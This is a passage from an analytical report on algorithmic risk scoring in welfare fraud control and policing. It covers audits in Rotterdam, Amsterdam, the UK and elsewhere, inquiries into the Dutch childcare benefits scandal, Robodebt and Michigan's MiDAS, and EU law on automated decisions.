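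Kawakami and colleagues watched staff use the tool for only seven recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions, which is enough to show that a behaviour occurs but not how common it is. Few agencies let researchers in as Allegheny and Douglas County did, and staff may be under more pressure to agree with the tool in agencies that refuse.

The Douglas County recordings do not depend on anyone's memory, but the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since staff chatted freely about their private lives. Recordings capture only what people say aloud. If a caseworker sees a score of 19 and silently drops her objection to an investigation, the transcript will not show that the score changed her mind.

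## Audits of welfare fraud and policing systems

Recordings and interviews show how officials respond to a case, while an audit can show how the case reached them. Much of the harm in fraud control comes from the selection itself. An innocent claimant may have to hand over bank statements, wait for money or let an investigator into the house, and a reviewer who later clears the claim cannot undo this.

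The tests outsiders can run depend on what the agency releases. If it releases a working copy of the model, they can change one fact about a person and see how the score changes. If it releases the results of investigations, they can count how many people in each group the model flagged wrongly. If it releases only predictions, they can check later records for the predicted events. None of these tests measures how much weight an official gave a flag, so it also matters whether the official knew that a model had picked the case.

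### Rotterdam's ranked list

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Reporters obtained the model after more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they tested the city's risk-scoring model. The city gave them the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data. It sent charts of each variable instead, but the file behind the charts turned out to contain the records of roughly 12,700 people, without names or postcodes.

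The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It passed them through 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and produced a score between 0 and 1. To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Listing everyone's Dutch as poor instead of good made them 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher.

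Changing one fact at a time can give a very different result from comparing real groups. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but by only 1.09 when the reporters changed only parenthood. Most of the difference came from facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. The effects of different traits also added up, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man.

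These tests show what raised the score, but not whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. To check this, the reporters needed to know which people in the data had broken the rules, and the city withheld that information on privacy grounds. The records were also unrepresentative. They included people whom the city had investigated in themed campaigns, such as one aimed at all young men on benefits in a neighbourhood. They covered only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had very little data on the group it scored highest.

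The city's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21 percent of recipients had broken some rule. If "better" means that the model's selections were correct 50 percent more often, about 32 percent of the people it flagged had broken a rule. Rule-breaking included failing to report a change in living arrangements or finances, which can be an honest mistake.

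Some flagged people only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to work out who lived there. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

The city also selected people for investigation at random and through its themed campaigns. Tests of the model cannot show whether investigators knew how a case had been selected. According to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that funds journalism, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

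Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had also found bias and that it had already changed the variables four times. It acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and said it was redesigning the system.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. Its Smart Check model screened new benefit applications, a job caseworkers normally did, and passed suspicious ones to an investigator. It used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city let reporters examine the model, ran their tests on its own data and gave them only totals to protect applicants' privacy.

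Developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The figures for the first version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
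|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the measure in the second row and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other measures. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In training, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and more weight to those they had not. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and others.

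From June to August 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to be right. The bias also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases before the pilot.

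It is hard to say how much of the reversal was real. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, a 22 percent gap would mean 88 women and 72 men, a difference chance could easily produce. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a human reviewing the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their earlier results for comparison.

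Smart Check screened every incoming application, so an investigator who knew about the pilot could infer that a referred file had a high score. The investigator could then request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. It was possible to break down a Smart Check score by feature, but this helps an investigator only if the city displays the breakdown.

The project manager wanted another year of testing because the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

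A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. One of the model's developers later pointed out that ending the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. According to a city adviser, more than half of all investigations of applications find nothing wrong.

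### A hidden flag in the UK

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a loan, called an advance, to cover the weeks before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. An employee reviews each flagged request and approves or declines it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), states that the employee reviewing a referral sees no risk rating and is not told that the model made it. The department also mixes these referrals with requests from a control group. An employee who does not know about a flag cannot defer to it, so this is a stronger safeguard than telling staff to use their judgement. Its strength depends on the mix, because if 95 of every 100 files came from the model, an employee could reasonably suspect that any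 given file had been flagged. The department withholds the scale of the model's use from its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

A human makes every decision to refuse a request, but the assessment also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". The department's "ultimate safeguard", that a human always decides, therefore does not cover every request. Before the department introduced its current controls, every claimant had to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances, so for most people the model means fewer checks.

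The assessment covers the year to March 2025 and gives two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model flagged requests from that group and from a comparison group. The second compares how often employees refused the flagged requests from each group. The department counts a refusal as a correct flag.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–24 | Age 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
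| Age 25–34 | Age 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Age 45–54 | Age 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Age 55–65 | Age 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as the comparison group to be flagged, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

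The ratios can be combined to estimate who bears the cost of wrong flags. If employees uphold a share *p* of flags on UK nationals, then non-UK nationals are flagged and later cleared this many times as often:

2.27 × (1 − 0.97*p*) / (1 − *p*)

The result is at least 2.27 for any value of *p*. A genuine applicant from abroad is therefore much more likely to face a review, even though flags are about equally reliable for both groups.

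The department treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It therefore approved the figures for couples, although employees upheld flags on couples only a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. If employees uphold 20 percent of flags on single claimants, they uphold about 5 percent of flags on couples, which means the model is wrong about nearly all the couples it flags. Couples would then be flagged and later cleared about as often as single people.

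The department does not publish *p*, but 20 percent is a plausible figure. It estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million, or 7.5 percent, of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances, and that the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of requests.

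The department also judges the model's accuracy by employees' decisions, which may be biased. Hiding the flag keeps it from influencing those decisions, but employees still see the claimant's details.

The 2025 assessment could test only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions on matters such as ethnicity. An internal analysis from February 2024, obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had also reported disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. According to the 2025 assessment, there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but the department would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

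When an employee approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day, compared with none for requests that no control selects. The median does not show how long the slowest cases take, and those matter most to someone who has run out of money.

### What the UK's auditors concluded

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough" to understand machine learning's impact, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* later noted that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals too often, making them more likely to have to find extra evidence. It put the savings since May 2022 at £4.4 million.

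*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told MPs its employees had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Amnesty International told the committee that the department might have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department told Trendall that "real people always make the final call" and that safeguards protect genuine claimants.

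The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reached a more favourable verdict in August 2026. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) closed an inquiry without further action after officials showed IMA staff classified evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Leaving out nationality does not prevent unequal treatment. Amsterdam's first model did not use it either, but wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

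The IMA also drew on a National Audit Office (NAO) report on the department's accounts, without giving its year. The NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates fraud and error across the benefit system but does not discuss the model. The department has since assessed the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee published the assessment in September 2026.

### Sweden and France

In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of a model used by Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency. The model selected claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. It was more likely to select claims from women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and those without a degree. Amnesty International reported that the highest-scoring cases went to fraud investigators, who started from an assumption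 of criminal intent. The investigators could therefore tell from a referral that the agency considered the case suspicious. Försäkringskassan replied that the system complied with the law and that publishing its details would help people evade it.

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, scores households to decide whom to check for overpayments. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier versions and found that a low income or unemployment raised the score. Some of this may reflect real differences in overpayment, since claimants whose benefits change with earnings have more to report and more chances to make a mistake. But CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, so it could not show how much. In October 2024, a group of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it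 discriminates against poorer and disabled people. The case was still under way in June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### Patrol predictions in Plainfield

The Markup had already examined PredPol when, after the company renamed itself Geolitica, it tested the company's predictions against crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey. Reporters took 23,631 predictions from 2018, each naming a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. They used only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so that a patrol could not have prevented the predicted crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, less than half a percent, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type.

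The predictions may still have been better than chance. Serious crime is rare in a small area during a single shift, and if a randomly chosen area had a 0.1 percent chance of a matching crime, a rate of 0.4 percent would be four times better. Unreported crimes also counted as misses. But an officer sent to one of these areas would almost always have found nothing, so the department had little reason to send anyone.

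Officers who opened the map knew that software had marked the area. The map showed them where and when to go and which crime to expect, but not the reasons for the prediction. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the department had rarely used the predictions, if at all, and had dropped the product.

### Traffic stops at the Border Patrol's request

In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination and route look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, which some officers call a "whisper stop". The police tell the driver the reason is speeding, a missed turn signal or an air freshener hanging from the mirror.

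At the request of Border Patrol agents, sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, pulled over Alek Schott, a Houston man, as he drove home from an overnight work trip to Carrizo Springs. The agents knew which hotel he had used and that he had met a colleague there. The deputies held him for more than an hour and searched his car but found nothing. Schott sued, and the deputy who stopped him testified that the Texas traffic code offers "thousands of things" to stop a vehicle for.

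An officer in this position knows that a federal agent is interested in the car, but may not know whether an algorithm, an informant or the agent's own hunch prompted the request. The officer therefore cannot judge how strong the suspicion is, or notice an innocent explanation for the route. The British department hides the flag so that an employee will judge only the evidence. A deputy who receives a whisper learns of the suspicion but not the evidence behind it, and may treat a driver's nervousness as support for the suspicion.

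US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections. The Associated Press found that the Border Patrol had tried to keep mention of the plate readers out of court documents and police reports. If a search finds nothing and the report mentions only a traffic offence, an auditor cannot count the stop as a false positive.

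## Inquiries into welfare systems that harmed claimants

An official inquiry can usually demand documents and testimony that an outside auditor can only request, so it is more likely to establish who handled a case and what that person knew. Inquiries, regulators and courts have examined three welfare systems that harmed large numbers of claimants: Dutch childcare benefits, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. Only the Dutch system used a risk score learned from data. The other two applied fixed rules, and their designers deliberately reduced the official's role.

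### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a state contribution to childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, before checking the claim, and recovers any overpayment later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the risk model that the office introduced in 2013. The office's director said the model was meant to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments.

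Software drafted a decision on every application or change. The model then scored each case from 0 to 1 by comparing it with past correct and incorrect applications on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications, and most of the other drafts automatically became formal decisions. As in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, the model's scores determined whose cases officials would look at.

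An employee could check the details alone, or could phone the parent, ask them for documents or invite them to a counter. The employee then approved or changed the decision, and the office paid any arrears. The parent might have to wait for the money until then.

The employee knew that the system had picked a case, but not why. British staff who review Universal Credit advances do not even know when the system has picked a case. An employee who knew that the distance to the nursery had raised the score could have asked the parent about it. Without a reason, the employee's natural response was to ask the parent to prove everything.

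One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, foreign applicants received nine more points than Dutch applicants on this indicator, which was not enough by itself to produce a high score. Most foreign parents who live in the country lawfully are entitled to the benefit by law, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It therefore rated entitled parents as a greater risk because they were foreign. Staff could also see the applicant's nationality during the manual check, so it could affect a case twice.

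The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later found that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

### What the model did and what people did

The Dutch tax office's risk model probably did not select most of the parents and caregivers falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff about 8,400 cases from 2013 to 2019, while Amnesty International (2021) puts the number of people falsely accused in the tens of thousands. The comparison is rough, partly because the office also said it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, which may have meant more than 100 in some months.

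Staff identified other suspects themselves. A tax authority team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare organisations, and looked up the nationalities of parents who used them. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports on harm involving AI. The model's score could therefore reflect a person's earlier suspicion.

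A flag alone could delay a payment, but the rules for recovering benefits could leave a parent with a ruinous debt. Until October 2019, the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had supported that reading. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove she had paid €300 of her own share could owe all €12,000.

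Managers made the treatment of parents harsher. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately severe, and a government advisory committee found that the office had deliberately pushed enforcement to its limits and beyond. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. A better model would have flagged fewer of the wrong people, but the parents it flagged still wouldn't have known which receipt to look for, and their debts would have been no smaller.

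Mark Rutte's government resigned over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The following year it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of fraud suspects, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator has since questioned whether other tax authority algorithms comply with data protection law.

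### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over the year.

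Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. If every dollar above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the calculation produces an apparent overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people who claim unemployment benefits have just lost or found a job.

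Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, officials stopped looking for this evidence and left recipients to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If recipients did not explain it, the scheme used the average. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her final report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

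The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. It also reduced every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging to zero, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

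As early as January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned that the scheme might need a change in the law. LSJ reports that the proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose how the department would use averaging, and that the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Ministers who relied on it to approve the scheme were therefore a weak check on the scheme.

Appeals were also a weak check. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging. A tribunal member could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but the department kept using the same calculation for people who did not.

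### MiDAS and fraud findings by default

In Michigan, an averaged wage could lead to a finding of fraud as well as a debt. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used its MiDAS software to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff considered such findings too punitive. The quotation comes from US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which sets out how the system worked:

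1. The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not listed wages by week, the software divided the total equally over 13 weeks.
2. If wages and benefits fell in the same quarter, the software flagged the case and sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits.
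3. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that did not mention fraud. They had ten days to answer, and people who received letters had 14.
4. If no answer came, the result was a finding of fraud. Some answers also led to one, such as "I needed the money", even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive.
5. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could demand the money with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and take it from wages and tax refunds.

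Staff could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire. In the case of Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, an examiner opened the fraud case in May 2014. An official had looked at her file, but a year later the agency based its finding of fraud on her failure to answer the questionnaire. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had been unaware of the questionnaire, though someone had checked her online account 22 times in the meantime.

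The software also lacked some of the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data.

### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan Public (2017) reported that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency first reviewed about 22,000 fraud cases that software had decided and upheld 1,462, an error rate of 93 percent. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all 62,784 cases in which a claimant had received a penalty and not appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that software had resolved and 44 percent of the 22,589 referred to an investigator.

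The difference of 41 percentage points is not a reliable measure of the benefit of human review. The agency did not refer cases at random, so those that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. Staff could also use the same decision rules as the software.

The 44 percent is more informative because it shows that having a person in the process was not enough to prevent wrong findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the reversals in about half of the cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of those, the finding relied on averaged wages. The officials had therefore either missed this fault in the evidence they were given or accepted it because agency policy allowed averaging.

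A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some people who had worked while claiming may therefore have been cleared for lack of proof.

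The agency and the claimants disagreed about how much of the work software had done. The agency estimated in court that only about 14.8 percent of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication", but it later counted 64 percent of the reviewed cases as resolved by software. The two figures may use different definitions. The claimants dropped their original allegation that hardly any human review took place and argued instead that the review was cursory.

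### Bringing staff back

In August 2015, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan shows how little power other officials had. The head of the policy unit said he had advised against the decision rules for fraud, but nobody had acted on his advice. The head of the overpayment collection unit could not stop a collection. When claimants rang her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call another number.

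Trained staff now had to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A federal settlement also committed the agency to tie wages to particular weeks, send its fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection during an appeal, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

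It is hard to say how much the staff improved decisions, because the agency also changed the evidence it used and its notices, and its reviews covered only findings from before the change. A lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that problems persisted under human oversight. A later audit covered January 2020 to December 2022, when the agency closed nearly all of its 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review. But it had not made payments on nearly 80 percent of about 800,000 fraud investigations that were still open, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. Claimants who no longer risked an automatic fraud finding could still go without money while they waited for a decision.

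### What the courts gave claimants

Cahoo and four other claimants sued officials and contractors in federal court. An appeal court let their main claim proceed in 2019, but the trial judge later refused to let them represent everyone affected, because claimants had faced different problems at different stages. In 2023 the appeal court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims, because no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were inadequate for these claimants, who had been able to appeal before losing any money (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

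Claimants had more success in a separate case in the state courts. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek money for a violation of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

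Michigan Public (2023) reported that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard. More than 3,000 people qualified, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. The average payment was therefore at most about $6,700, before any legal fees.

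### The official's position in each system

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the case | Staff, if the model or a fraud team selected it | Often no official before the debt notice | Software alone in many cases, staff in others |
| What they could see | The file and the applicant's nationality, but not the reasons for the score | Annual income, often without the dates of work | Quarterly wages, sometimes averaged, and any reply |
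| How long they had | As long as staffing allowed | No time, where nobody reviewed the case | No known limit for staff; 10 or 14 days for claimants to reply |
| Could they stop the outcome? | Staff could approve payment | Tribunal members could cancel single debts | Staff could decide a case, but often by the software's rules |
| Who had to prove the case | The parent | The recipient | The claimant |

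The three systems were most alike in placing the burden of proof on the claimant. An agency that accuses someone of fraud would normally have to prove it, and Michigan's law required an intentional misrepresentation. In practice, all three agencies treated a mismatch or a missing document as sufficient evidence until the claimant disproved it. The official then checks whether the claimant has sent enough paperwork rather than whether the evidence shows fraud, so even a careful check may confirm a wrong accusation.

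Claimants often had difficulty supplying the required proof. Robodebt and MiDAS both covered jobs from several years earlier, for which people might no longer have payslips, and Dutch parents could not find out what proof was missing.

Michigan made this worse by treating silence as proof of fraud. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud, and 600 never see the message, with honest and dishonest people equally likely to miss it. Finding fraud by default in those 600 cases would be right about 60 times and wrong about 540 times. Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are less likely to reply than honest ones.

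Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue in *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) that human oversight requires actual power to intervene, including by modifying or suspending the system. By that standard, most of the officials in these cases had too little power. A Dutch employee could release one family's payment but could not change the model or the recovery rules.

### Why failures are incomplete evidence

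Governments seldom hold inquiries into systems that work reasonably well, so these three cases cannot show which features cause harm. All three systems put the burden of proof on claimants, but many benefit offices that have never had a scandal also ask people to document their income. To find out how much the burden matters, researchers would need to compare similar agencies that differ in who bears it, including agencies that have drawn no complaints.

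Inquiries also rely on testimony from people who have reasons to defend themselves. The head of Michigan's policy unit testified that he had opposed the fraud rules, but the court could not tell whether he had warned Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with the system.

Some failures may never be investigated. The Dutch regulator began its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator in writing that nationality was not used to select childcare claims for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not concede that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete until April 2019, when investigators were questioning staff and inspecting the computer systems.

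## What the law counts as a human decision

Michigan's claimants won their settlement because the state had taken money without fair notice or a hearing. Under European data protection law, people can instead complain that no human really made the decision. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on how much an official must contribute for the law to count a decision as human, and the EU, the UK and Canada have set different tests.

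### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the right works as a ban, which an organisation can violate even if nobody has invoked the right.

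Whether the use of Rotterdam's fraud model counts as solely automated decision-making depends on which decision a court looks at. An investigator decided whether to cut a benefit after checking documents or visiting the home, so that decision was not solely automated. But the choice of whom to investigate came earlier, and if nobody reviewed the ranked list, the people at the top were selected by their scores alone. A court would then have to decide whether being investigated is a significant effect. It probably is if investigators visit the home and count toothbrushes, but probably not if they only request one payslip.

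Police and other criminal justice bodies come under a separate EU directive with similar restrictions.

Read literally, Article 22 stops applying as soon as a person has any part in the decision. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Under that guidance, Article 22 still applies if a clerk signs whatever appears on the screen.

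### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Those customers generally could not explain a score either, because they did not have those details.

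According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, one company could calculate the score and another could act on it, and neither would have to comply with the restrictions on automated decisions.

The SCHUFA ruling could well apply to schemes like Poland's profiling of unemployed people, in which clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, reports that staff had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override a profile, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. No court has applied the ruling to the Polish scheme, because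 Poland abolished it four years before the ruling.

An employment office like Poland's could argue that SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, whereas the office both produces the profile and acts on it, so the body making the decision can also explain the profile. But the Court also relied on the broad meaning of "decision", which does not depend on how many organisations take part. A claimant could reasonably use that part of the ruling against a single agency.

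It is also unclear how closely officials must follow a score before it has a determining role. The Court relied on the share of low scores that led to refusal, which can differ from the overall rate at which officials agree with a system. Suppose a system recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 claims, and officials grant 50 of those 200 but follow every other recommendation. They agree with the system in 95 percent of all cases but accept only 75 percent of its recommendations to refuse, which falls short of "almost all".

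The share of low scores that led to refusal does not measure how much the scores influenced the banks, since the banks might have refused the same people using their own information. The Court did not require an experiment to rule this out. That helps claimants, who are more likely to obtain an agency's count of how often officials overrode the score than to persuade the agency to run an experiment.

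Under the ruling, an agency may still use a score that determines a decision, but only if a law authorises its use and includes safeguards, including the affected person's right to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision.

### Explaining an automated decision

People subject to automated decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An account of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy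 must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

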